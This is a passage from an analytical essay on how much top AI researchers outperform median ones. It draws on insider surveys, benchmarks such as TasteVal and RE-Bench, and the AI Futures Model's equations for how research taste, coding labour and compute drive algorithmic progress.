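These counts allow a rough estimate of how often a discoverer is irreplaceable. Suppose many people each have a small, independent chance of making a given discovery. The number who succeed then follows a Poisson distribution with average *μ*, and cases with three discoverers are *μ*/3 times as common as cases with two. Merton's figures give *μ* ≈ 0.85. For any one discoverer, the chance that nobody else makes the same discovery at about the same time is e^(−0.85), or about 43%.

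The true figure could well be lower, because people who learn that someone has beaten them often drop the work and never appear in such a list. It could also be higher, because historians sometimes count discoveries as the same when they are only similar. Even when nobody else finds an idea at about the same time, somebody may find it a few years later.

Merton still thought great scientists were important. The nineteenth-century physicist Lord Kelvin acknowledged at least 32 cases in which others had independently made the same discovery as he had. Each discovery would have been made without Kelvin, but it took 30 other people, several of them also great scientists, to make them all. This overstates his lead, since those 30 people also made discoveries that he didn't. But it shows that a researcher can be many times as productive as others even if someone else could have made each of the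 same advances.

In AI, thousands of researchers read the same papers and try to improve similar models, which should make it more likely that several of them find the same idea. But testing an idea about large models takes a large experiment, which only a few companies can afford. A researcher elsewhere may have the same idea at the same time and never find out whether it works.

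## Asking AI researchers and testing them on the same tasks

When a star researcher joins or leaves a company, its chips, money and other staff usually change too, so the company's later progress is weak evidence of how much individual researchers differ. A more direct approach is to ask people inside the companies how much better their best colleagues are, or to give several researchers the same task and the same computing power. Both kinds of evidence are limited. The two surveys had eight and twelve respondents, and the people who designed the tests mainly wanted to compare AI systems with humans, not humans with each other.

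### What insiders guess

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) is part of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 before they saw the answers. The respondents estimated that choosing experiments better would by itself make research 3.25 times as fast. If the parts multiply, everything else, such as faster coding, contributes a factor of about 1.9.

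These answers compare two imaginary companies, not two people. Faster staff speed up a company less than proportionally, because they share the same chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that researchers who worked 30 times as fast would make progress only about 7 times as fast. On a curve through that estimate, making progress 1.9 times as fast requires people who work about 3 times as fast. Choosing better experiments doesn't run into the same limit, because it makes each experiment worth more. Multiplying the factor of 3.25 for better experiments by the factor of 3 for speed gives about 10, so the eight insiders' answers imply that the best person at a leading company is a 10x researcher compared with that company's median. This is near the bottom of the range of 9 to 36 that the survey of professors implied for the best researcher in 1,000 at a selective company.

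Eight friends are a poor sample. People who forecast the automation of AI research probably have friends who share some of their views. Nobody checked the answers against a record of anyone's work. The respondents also knew how their colleagues' projects had turned out, and if luck largely decides that, as it seems to for physicists' papers, they may have mistaken some luck for ability. Still, unlike people who count papers, they had watched their colleagues work.

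Answers to such questions also depend on the wording. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite another survey, from March 2024, in which five current or former employees of leading companies imagined having 30 AI copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. Their direct estimates of the speed-up averaged about 5x, but their estimates of its separate causes typically multiplied to about 14x.

A real company already employs its best people, so it would gain less than 6.25 times from bringing everyone else up to their level. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that it would gain half as many doublings, which gives a factor of 2.5 (the square root of 6.25). Their 90% range is 1.25 to 5.

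The same forecasters later got answers from twelve people about how research taste is distributed. On a lognormal curve, each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, whether it is measured from the median or the 90th percentile, while on a power law the factor grows towards the top. The answers fitted the lognormal curve. In a group of 1,000 researchers, the typical respondent's factor near the top was 1.01 times the factor over the whole upper half, and in a group of 100 it was 0.95.

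This is weak evidence against a power law, because twelve guesses are too few to detect the small difference between the two curves here. In their own model, the forecasters assume that the best researcher in 1,000 has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. A power law with that ratio would have given a result of about 1.1 to 1.3 instead of 1. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), data support only some of the model's inputs, and the rest are intuitive guesses.

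### The same task, chip and deadline

In 2024, METR, a research group that tests AI systems, compared 61 human experts on AI research tasks. Its RE-Bench has seven tasks in machine-learning engineering, such as making a program run faster on an AI chip. The experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. They scored zero in 18% of the attempts, and in 24% they matched or beat a strong solution that METR had prepared.

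That is a wide spread for people with the same amount of time. But most of the experts made only one attempt, so we can't tell from the scores whether someone did well because of ability, an easy task, or a lucky first idea. The comparison also depends on the time limit. The best AI systems scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but only half as high when both had 32 hours. A different time limit could presumably also change which of two people scores higher, if one starts quickly and the other keeps improving.

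RE-Bench tests coding and judgement together, so someone who designs good experiments but programs slowly gets a low score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two. Participants, who may be people or AI models, only describe experiments and read the results. The same AI coding agent writes the programs for every participant, runs them on a single H100 (an Nvidia AI chip), and reports what happened without giving advice. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first.

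Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that AI models can't learn the answers in advance, but they published one task they hadn't used. In it, the researcher has to choose about a tenth of a large pool of raw web text in nine languages. The coding agent trains a small language model on the selection, and the score depends on how well that model predicts good text in all nine languages. A sensible first experiment gives each language an equal share, with no filtering. Later ones might remove spam or give a larger share to the languages in which the model does worst. Every experiment uses some of the 40 hours.

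The test measures taste by how much compute it saves. If the best expert needs 40 hours to reach a certain score and a model needs 20, the model counts as having twice the expert's taste. When two attempts end with different scores, Jaffe and Sherburn work out how quickly the better attempt reached the lower score.

The 24 experts recruited for the study had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They were paid to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting the tasks, and they weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best human attempt became the baseline. Each AI model made six attempts per task.

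Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the baseline, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its average attempt cost $282, while an expert's cost $9,123, most of it salary. The 2.3 figure is partly indirect, because Jaffe and Sherburn compared Opus 5.5 with the slightly older Opus 5.0 and then converted the result using models they could compare with both Opus 5.0 and the experts.

Jaffe and Sherburn mention "a large variance in human performance" on TasteVal, but they don't list the experts' individual scores. They plot the middle range of the scores for all the tasks together, which doesn't show how far the best expert outscored the others on any one task.

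The strongest experts began by measuring how much the result changed when they repeated the same run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated a run. The human experts also tended to change one thing at a time. Colleagues could learn such habits, so any advantage from them should shrink once a company teaches them to everyone.

### Two ratios from the same attempts

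Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert attempt gets 1. The table shows how much the two measures differ.

| | Efficiency in using compute (best expert attempts = 1) | Final score (best expert attempts = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
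| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 is more than twice as efficient as the best experts, but its final score is only 14% higher because scores rise slowly late in an attempt. The best experts are about 33 times as efficient as GPT-4, but their final score is only 4.5 times as high.

If final scores kept rising with efficiency at the rate the Opus 5.5 figures imply, someone ten times as efficient as the baseline would score about 44% higher. Someone 10,000 times as efficient would score about four times as high as the baseline, and would need only 14 seconds of computing to match what took the baseline 40 hours. The same researcher could therefore be called 10,000x by compute saved or 4x by results, which is another reason to ask what an "Nx" figure measures.

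The choice also affects how fast AI seems to be catching up. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores have doubled about every 15 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration.

### The best of three is not the best in the field

Opus 5.5 beat the best of the experts who happened to attempt each task, which is very different from beating the best researcher in the field. With 24 experts and eight tasks, each task had three experts on average. The best of three random attempts is typically at about the 79th percentile of all attempts such experts might make, and the best of two is at about the 71st.

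The efficiency of the best attempt in 1,000 depends on how much experts differ on the same task, and Jaffe and Sherburn give no figure for that. If experts differed as little as programmers who work on the same task, with a 90–10 ratio of 3.7, the best attempt would be about three times as efficient as the baseline. If the ratio were 19, as estimated for an AI company that selects its staff imperfectly, the best attempt would be about 14 times as efficient. Opus 5.5, at 2.3 times, would fall short in both cases, although the top of its 95% interval is above the lower figure. The comparison is rough because these ratios come from measures other than compute saved.

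In other ways the baseline is quite demanding. It combines the winners of eight tasks, and few people would do that well on all eight. If an expert's results on different tasks were unrelated, only about one expert in 100 would average as high as the 79th percentile. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the best human attempt with the model's average attempt, not its best.

However, the experts were new to the set-up. An AI monitor rejected many of their early requests, mostly for being too vague for the coding agent to carry out. In the last ten hours of computing, the share of rejected requests was 69% lower than in the first ten. Some of the variation between experts may therefore reflect how quickly they learned to write instructions for an AI agent.

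### Is saving compute the same as taste?

TasteVal doesn't test the choice of problems, which is part of research taste, because everyone is given a problem to work on. It also provides a clear score, while researchers at AI companies often have to invent their own measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two AI models on four of the tasks, the models' efficiency roughly halved. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and no human expert tried the harder version, so experts' efficiency might have fallen just as much.

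The test also measured little of the experts' ability to invent, because forty hours on one chip gives people with original ideas almost no chance to stand out. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model sort the final submissions by originality. Among the experts' submissions, 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% changed a known component. None of them included a component new to the literature, and neither did any of the 540 AI submissions that were sorted.

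But a company short of chips wants more progress from the same experiments, and TasteVal measures that more directly than citations or salaries do. This definition also suits forecasters who need to quantify how taste affects AI progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped design the test.

*TastyBench* tried to measure the missing skill of choosing good projects by testing whether AI models could predict how quickly papers would collect citations. The models did poorly. Its developers suspect that citations are a flawed measure, which seems right given the evidence that scientists copy many of their citations from other papers.

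### Do researchers agree on which ideas are good?

Researchers have to choose a project before they know the result. If taste in projects is a single skill that good researchers share, those researchers should tend to prefer the same proposals.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this with ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. The researchers rated 135 AI-written proposals for safety experiments on a scale from 1 to 5. Four researchers rated each group of three proposals. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the researchers in the other pair, who had discussed the proposals separately.

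Before discussion, researchers agreed 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, they agreed on 49% of all judgements, and on 68% of those in which the researcher reported strong confidence, which were fewer than a fifth of the total. Discussion on its own therefore did not bring people in different pairs closer together.

Suppose that one of two proposals is better and that each researcher independently picks it with probability *p*. Two researchers then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². The last column of the table gives the *p* that would produce the observed agreement.

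| Judgements compared | Agreement | Implied chance of picking the better proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion, all | 53% | 62% |
| Before discussion, strong confidence | 59% | 71% |
| After discussion, all | 49% | 50% |
| After discussion, strong confidence | 68% | 80% |
| Final set of 92 pairs | 77% | 87% |

For the final set, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which the researcher's scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points. The best AI model they tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the researcher's preferred proposal in 60% of these pairs.

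Agreement can be low even if some researchers have excellent taste. Suppose that three of the ten could always identify the better proposal and the other seven guessed. The three would always agree with each other, and every other pair of researchers would agree half the time, which gives an average of 53%. Ten equally good judges who were each right 62% of the time would produce the same figure. A few people may therefore have far better taste than the rest, but their colleagues would probably struggle to identify them by comparing opinions.

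The proposals may also have been too similar. They all came from the same model, and Baig and colleagues had already filtered out weaker ones. If two proposals are about equally good, disagreement about them isn't evidence about taste.

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can fix both problems. In 23% of cases, however, the researchers disagreed about a factual question, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, which an experiment might later answer. In another 21%, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success, and disagreements of this kind may have no right answer.

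Experts have agreed more in other tests, but they were still far from a consensus. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas, and the correlation between their scores averaged 0.57. If scores follow a bell curve, two experts with that correlation agree on which of two ideas is better about 69% of the time. Scores from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts' scores, about the same as the correlation between experts.

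*Ideation Arena* (2026) had a much larger panel of 105 experts, who compared two ideas at a time. They agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time, but this figure is hard to compare with the others because the experts could declare a tie. Their agreement was about 0.6 on another measure, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

### Do researchers have the same ideas?

Epoch AI's example of the ten experiments assumed that all very good researchers would arrive at the same two insights. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how much researchers' ideas overlap, though it was designed to test AI models.

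Zhong and colleagues gave six AI models the literature up to the end of 2025 in four fields of AI research and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. They compared these proposals with papers that human researchers published in the same fields between January and August 2026. As a baseline, they also compared the human papers with one another. Another AI model judged whether two documents had the same type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan.

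Depending on the field, 19% to 28% of the papers addressed the same problem as at least one of the five most similar papers, but only 4% to 7% used the same approach. If researchers at an AI company differ this much in their approaches, a second very good researcher will usually try something the first wouldn't have. That weakens the case for paying one star far more than several people who are nearly as good.

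But published papers probably understate the overlap, because researchers often drop or change a project when someone else publishes the idea first. Different approaches can also produce the same gain. If two methods each make training 20% cheaper by removing the same waste, a company that uses both saves little more than it would with one.

On average, the AI models' proposals matched the human papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. This low score may not mean the models have poor taste. Llama 4 Scout, a model from Meta, matched the most human ideas but got the lowest ratings from human reviewers. A brilliant researcher whose ideas nobody else had would also score badly on this test.

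Zhong and colleagues therefore asked eleven reviewers to rate 192 documents, half of them AI proposals and half human papers, without telling them which was which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the reviewers rated the expected success of the AI proposals at 50 on average and that of the human papers at 71. However, they recognised 86% of the AI proposals as written by AI. The human papers also had an advantage because people are more likely to publish an idea if it has already worked. The six models didn't include the strongest ones available, such as those that did best on TasteVal.

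### One ranking or many

If experienced researchers can't agree on which of two proposals is better, they may also disagree on which of two researchers has better taste. Someone who values novelty will rank colleagues differently from someone who values a high chance of success. The first ranking may be more useful in a field where a few bold ideas matter most, but a team that has to finish a model by next month will probably prefer the second.

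TasteVal shows that rankings can also vary when the goal is clear. A model's efficiency compared with the experts often differed by orders of magnitude between tasks, so a single average such as 2.3 leaves out large differences. Jaffe and Sherburn don't say whether the same is true of people. If it is, someone who is a 10x researcher on one problem may be ordinary on the next, and a company would gain more from matching people to problems than from hiring whoever has the best average.

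The difficulty affects the survey of eight insiders too. A respondent asked to imagine a company where everyone is as good as the best may combine one colleague's coding with another's judgement and a third's knowledge of chips. This imaginary person is better than any real employee, so the answer would exaggerate the gap between the median researcher and the best one.

A creator of *TASTE* also distinguishes taste in research whose results are easy to check from taste in research whose results are hard to check. Research on better training methods is mostly the first kind, because a company can measure whether a model improves. Many questions about the safety of future AI systems are the second kind. A researcher's record in one kind may therefore be a poor guide to their taste in the other.

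Jaffe and Sherburn's method could show whether the same people do best on every task if each researcher attempted all of them. At $9,123 per attempt, having 20 researchers attempt all eight tasks would cost about $1.5 million, which is not much more than Anthropic spends on an average employee in a year.

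## How much better researchers add when compute is limited

Better research taste lets a company learn more from each experiment. Faster coding lets it prepare more experiments, but if all the chips are busy, the extra ones have to wait. Better researchers speed up AI progress more when more of that progress comes from methods, because they have little control over how many chips the company owns.

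### How much progress comes from methods

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's figures for pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and many took far fewer. Kaplan thinks a company might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that number in one training run.

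"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) notes that Anthropic didn't disclose what each new method contributed, so outsiders can't tell which ideas produced the improvement.

Some of the gains came after pretraining. Three Claude Sonnet models from June 2024 to February 2025 had the same pretraining loss, but their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability rose from 130 to 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had nearly the same loss, and scored 127 and 149. Training after pretraining relies on reinforcement learning, which also takes compute, so not all of the improvement is due to researchers.

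Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. This is compatible with his view of algorithmic progress, because a company may need only modest compute to train a model with good methods but much more to find those methods.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. Together, these rates would make effective compute grow about 25-fold a year, with better methods supplying roughly 56% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. A progress multiplier of 2 applies only to that 56%, so effective compute would grow about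 1.6 times as fast on the same scale.

Estimates of how much researchers add also depend on the measure used. According to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling 4 to 10 times as fast since early 2026, without a similar acceleration in general capability. Judging new recruits by loss could therefore credit them with a much larger multiplier than judging them by what the models can do.

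### A few innovations that pay off at scale

One estimate is that AI methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues later tried to trace this gain to particular innovations by removing them from a small language model and measuring how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. Most innovations saved less than a factor of 2. The separate savings multiply to a factor of 21.7, but together the innovations saved only a factor of 7.9. So ten researchers with one improvement each can add much less than ten times what one of them adds.

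Most of the missing gain seems to come from innovations that help more as models get larger. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that processes text one word at a time. The transformer's advantage was about 8-fold at a low level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute that notable models typically used in 2023 gives an early transformer a 352-fold advantage. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, added a factor of 3.7. Together, these two innovations account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

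They extrapolated very far, because their largest model had only 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers). They didn't test better training data, and their study stops in 2023, before companies began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning for reasoning. The exact 88% figure is therefore not very reliable, but the finding that most of the innovations they tested had small effects comes directly from the experiments.

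If two innovations produced most of the progress, the people who recognised their promise mattered a great deal. Suppose a researcher thinks of several experiments at random and always runs the best one. If the value of experiments follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of half the average, the best of ten is typically worth about 1.75 times the average, and the best of 10,000 only 2.9 times. On the simple power law from the beginning, where experiments ten times as valuable are a tenth as common, the best of 10,000 is worth nearly 1,000 times as much as the best of ten. But the researcher has to recognise the best experiment before running it, and the researchers who rated safety proposals barely agreed on which of two proposals was better.

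Researchers also find it harder to succeed on taste alone when an idea's benefits are much larger at scale. A small experiment would have shown only a fraction of the transformer's eventual advantage. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some useful methods may even look harmful in small tests. A researcher who suspects that an idea is one of these has to persuade someone to commit a lot of compute to it, or wait.

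*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better methods improve a model only up to a limit set by the available training compute. In that case, a brilliant team could make five years' worth of discoveries in one year, but the company would have to buy more chips to get most of the benefit.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this inflates estimates of algorithmic progress, but thinks the effect is probably small. He argues that companies probably compare methods every few months, so compute has little time to grow between comparisons. In his example, which uses made-up numbers, a company triples its training compute between 2025 and 2026. With its old methods, it would have needed another 3.3 times as much compute to get the same result, so it credits the new methods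 with a 3.3-fold gain. If it tried the new methods with the 2025 amount of compute, the gain might be 2.5-fold.

This seems right for ordinary improvements, though less so for an innovation like the transformer, which kept gaining value for years. Anyone estimating what better researchers add should therefore specify whether the company's training compute is also growing.

### The AI Futures Model, step by step

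The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group that published *AI 2027*, calculates the speed of progress from research taste, coding and compute. In the group's earlier timelines model, labour was the only input to algorithmic progress. Adding experiment compute moved the predicted date of fully automated coding about a year later.

The first step calculates experiment throughput, *X*, which is roughly how much experimental work a company gets done:

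*X* = (*α* × *c*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*) × *l*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

where *c* = *C*^0.65 and *l* = *L*^0.5

*C* is experiment compute and *L* is coding labour, both expressed as multiples of today's level. The exponent of 0.5 means four times as many coders count as only twice the labour, because people working in parallel duplicate each other's work and wait for one another. Compute also has diminishing returns, so ten times as much counts as about 4.5 times. The weight *α* sets how much compute matters relative to labour.

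*ρ* determines how easily compute and coding labour can replace each other. The forecasters' central estimate of it is −0.155. If *ρ* is negative and compute is fixed, throughput can't exceed *α*^(1/*ρ*), the value it approaches as coding labour grows without limit and *l*^*ρ* shrinks to zero.

The next step brings in research taste, *T*:

research effort = *T* × *X*

Taste here means the value a company gets from each experiment. Doubling a company's taste increases its progress as much as doubling the number of experiments it runs.

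Research effort then improves software efficiency, *S*, which is how much the company's methods get out of a given amount of training compute:

growth of *S* per unit of time = *S*^(1 − *β*) × research effort

*β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If *β* is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research effort as the one before. Effective compute is *S* times training compute.

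The forecasters model research taste with a lognormal curve, in which the best researcher in 1,000 has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. This implies that a researcher at the 90th percentile has 3.0 times the taste of one at the 10th. The equivalent ratio for programmers who do the same task is slightly larger, at 3.7. These forecasters therefore assume a fairly small spread in taste, even though they take very fast AI progress seriously.

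### Ten times the coders or ten times the compute

If *α* is 0.5, a value chosen purely for illustration, and a company hires ten times as many coders, *l* rises to 3.2 and *l*^*ρ* falls to 0.84. The average of 0.84 and 1 is 0.92, and raising this to the power 1/*ρ*, or −6.45, gives 1.7, so research becomes only 1.7 times as fast.

Now suppose the company keeps the same chips and the same number of staff, but everyone has the taste of the best researcher in 1,000, which is 3.7 times the median. Average taste in the original lognormal distribution is 1.09 times the median, because a few people are far above it. The change therefore multiplies research effort by 3.7/1.09, or 3.4. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so the shortage of chips doesn't limit the gain.

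| Change at the company | Research effort, compared with today |
|---|---|
| Ten times as many coders | 1.7 |
| The same coders, each ten times as fast | 2.9 |
| Ten times the experiment compute | 2.0 |
| A tenth of the experiment compute | 0.45 |
| Unlimited coders | 88 |
| Everyone has the taste of the best in 1,000 | 3.4 |
| The same taste and ten times the compute | 6.8 |

The second row treats faster coders differently from more coders. One coder who works ten times as fast doesn't have to wait for nine colleagues, so the penalty for working in parallel shouldn't apply. With these parameters, a company would need 100 ordinary coders to match one who is ten times as fast. A 10x programmer in the original sense could therefore be worth far more than ten colleagues, but a company staffed entirely by them would still get less than three times as much research done.

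The forecasters chose their parameters partly by estimating what would happen if a company had much more or less compute, or unlimited coders. These effects are hard to estimate, even for insiders. Someone asked about losing 90% of the chips may picture the first month, with half the projects cancelled. Over a year or two, researchers would find ways to test their ideas with less compute, and the loss would probably shrink. With ten times the compute, the gain could start small and grow, since staff would need time to learn to use it well.

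The speedup from unlimited coders is especially uncertain. The forecasters' 90% range is from 2 to 201 times. If *ρ* stays at −0.155, this range corresponds to values of *α* from 0.90 down to 0.44, and ten times as many coders would speed up research by between 1.1 and 1.9 times. Even 1.9 times is well below the 3.4 times from better taste.

But the comparison is somewhat unfair to coders, because a company can hire ten times as many of them, whereas nobody can hire 1,000 people who all have the taste of the best one. The figure of 3.4 is useful mainly for thinking about software that a company could copy.

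### Averages and leaders

The model measures a company's taste as the average taste of its researchers, so a single top researcher makes little difference. If someone with median taste replaced the best person in a staff of 1,000, the average would fall by 2.7/1,000 and research effort would fall by 0.25%.

One critic objected that this is unrealistic because the top 0.3% of researchers set the direction for everyone else, and so add more than their share of the average. The developers replied that they had meant to replace the average with something better but had run out of time. They said that doing it properly would require modeling how much compute each researcher controls, which would be complicated.

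The choice of leader could make a very large difference. Suppose a company's taste is the square root of the product of its leader's taste and its staff's average taste, so that the leader counts for as much as everyone else combined. If the leader's taste is 3.7 and the staff average is 1.09, the company's taste is 2.0. With a leader of median taste, it would be only 1.05, so appointing the better leader would nearly double the speed of research.

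The leader can still be replaced. In a company of 1,000, the second-best researcher might be at the 99.8th percentile, with 3.4 times the median taste. If the best researcher left and the company promoted the second-best, its research effort would fall by about 4%. The large loss occurs only if the company can't recognise who is second-best, which is a serious possibility when colleagues disagree about whose ideas are good.

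If leaders matter this much, there is also less to gain from raising everyone else to their level, because the company already uses its best person's judgement for the most important decisions. Giving the entire staff that person's taste would raise research effort by a factor of 1.8, compared with 3.4 under simple averaging. Someone who believes a few leaders drive progress should therefore expect less from a thousand copies of them. Kokotajlo and Lifland's earlier assumption, that a real company would get only half the doublings of an all-median company, has the same effect.

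A company could also make its average experiment 1.2 times as valuable by allocating experiment compute in proportion to researchers' taste instead of equally. If taste varied as widely as productivity does among the professors, where the best in 1,000 is 58 times as productive as the median, the average experiment would be 5.6 times as valuable. These are upper limits, because even excellent researchers have a limited number of good ideas, and managers have to guess who has good taste.

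### Whether labour can replace compute

The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − *ρ*), measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, fixed compute eventually limits progress. The AI Futures Project's value of *ρ* corresponds to an elasticity of 0.87.

Some other forecasts, such as METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), use an elasticity of exactly 1, which gives a simpler formula called Cobb-Douglas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses Ryan Greenblatt's version, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. The table compares this version with the AI Futures Project's formula and with an illustrative formula in which labour is a much poorer substitute for compute.

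| Formula | Ten times the labour | Ten times the compute | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, with *α* = 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 88 |
| Greenblatt's formula, from Tadepalli | 3.5 | 2.8 | no ceiling |
| *ρ* = −1, *α* = 0.5, no other diminishing returns | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2 |

The first and last formulas give nearly the same result for ten times the labour, but their ceilings are 88 and 2. A company that hired ten times as many people could therefore learn very little about the effect of a million times as many. So evidence from human staff is much more useful for judging the value of the next hundred hires than for predicting an intelligence explosion.

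Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They got opposite results depending on how they measured compute. When they used the amount available for research, the elasticity was about 2.6, which would mean that labour replaces compute very easily. When they divided that amount by the size of the largest training runs, the elasticity was close to zero, which would mean that extra labour is almost useless without more compute.

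The two versions differ in what counts as an experiment. Suppose a company has 1,000 times as many chips as it had some years ago, but its largest models also take 1,000 times as much compute to train. It can run far more experiments of the old size. But if an experiment has to be, say, at least 1% as large as the company's largest model to be informative, the company can run only as many as before.

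Past AI progress is some evidence for the first version. With *ρ* = −1, a company with today's staff and a thousandth of its experiment compute would make progress about 500 times more slowly. With the AI Futures Project's parameters, it would be about 14 times slower. AI researchers used to make rapid progress with a tiny fraction of today's compute, so the factor of 500 is hard to believe. However, this argument is much weaker if they could do so only because the best models were small and took little compute to experiment on.

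Which estimate is right probably depends on the idea being tested. A small experiment can show that a bug fix or a memory-saving trick works, but an innovation whose benefits grow with scale, as the transformer's did, needs large experiments. If most future gains come from innovations that need large experiments, the pessimistic estimate is closer to the truth, and a researcher who can predict large-scale results from small experiments would be extremely valuable.

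Researchers could also shift to work that needs less compute. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks a company with vast amounts of labour would do this. The model leaves this shift out, so Lifland forecasts slightly faster progress to allow for it. We can't tell from past data how much it would help, because no company has yet had so much more labour than compute.

Better researchers also give a company a reason to buy more compute. METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50%, reasoning that if AI tools made researchers more productive, the company would want to expand their compute in proportion.

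The same reasoning applies to hiring stars. In Greenblatt's formula, if a company's staff does twice as much work, progress becomes 1.5 times as fast. If the company then doubles its compute to keep pace, progress becomes twice as fast. An outsider who saw only the faster progress might credit the recruits with all of it. The recruits would deserve part of the credit for the added compute too, if the company wouldn't have bought it otherwise. This makes Meta's rise after 2025 even harder to interpret, because its recruits and its computing power arrived at around the same time.

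### Whether skill multiplies experiments or only adds labour

A more basic disagreement is about where skill belongs in the formula. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* counts all the thinking that goes into research as labour, so the ceiling on progress holds no matter how many researchers a company has or how fast or smart they are. The AI Futures Project puts taste outside the formula for throughput, so better taste can speed up progress beyond that ceiling.

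Neither choice is obviously right. Even a brilliant researcher has to run an experiment to learn its result, and at some point will have found the best use for every chip. But it seems wrong to treat good judgement as equivalent to writing more code. On TasteVal, where the same coding agent wrote everyone's programs, some participants needed several times as much compute as others to get the same result. This is direct evidence that taste can multiply the value of compute, at least on problems small enough for one chip.

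The multiplication probably works best for modest differences in taste. A researcher with twice the median taste might skip the half of all experiments that would have been uninformative. Once a researcher skips all the uninformative experiments, any further gains have to come from better ideas than any the median researcher would have tried.

### How long a better staff keeps its lead

In the AI Futures Project's equation, efficiency depends on the total research effort so far, whatever the value of *β*. A company that makes 3.4 times the effort therefore reaches each level of efficiency sooner, but then has to work on harder problems. Its methods won't keep improving 3.4 times as fast forever.

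Suppose an ordinary company doubles its research effort every year by buying chips and hiring people. A rival's effort grows just as fast but is always 3.4 times as large. The rival matches the ordinary company's first year of progress in four and a half months, and its first five years in three years and four months. The rival's lead keeps growing but never exceeds about 21 months, because the ordinary company takes that long to increase its own effort 3.4-fold.

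With a multiplier of 24, the lead would approach four and a half years. That would be decisive in a commercial race, but it is a much smaller change than one might expect from the multiplier. Forecasters can easily miss this. AI Futures Project says its earlier timelines model implicitly assumed that doubling research progress would permanently double the growth rate of efficiency. Correcting this error was one reason its forecasts moved to later dates.

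The lead could grow if better methods let the company do research faster. Investors may also give more money to whoever is ahead. But rivals can copy published methods and hire people who know the secret ones, so most companies would probably keep less of the lead than this calculation implies.

### From 3.7 to 58

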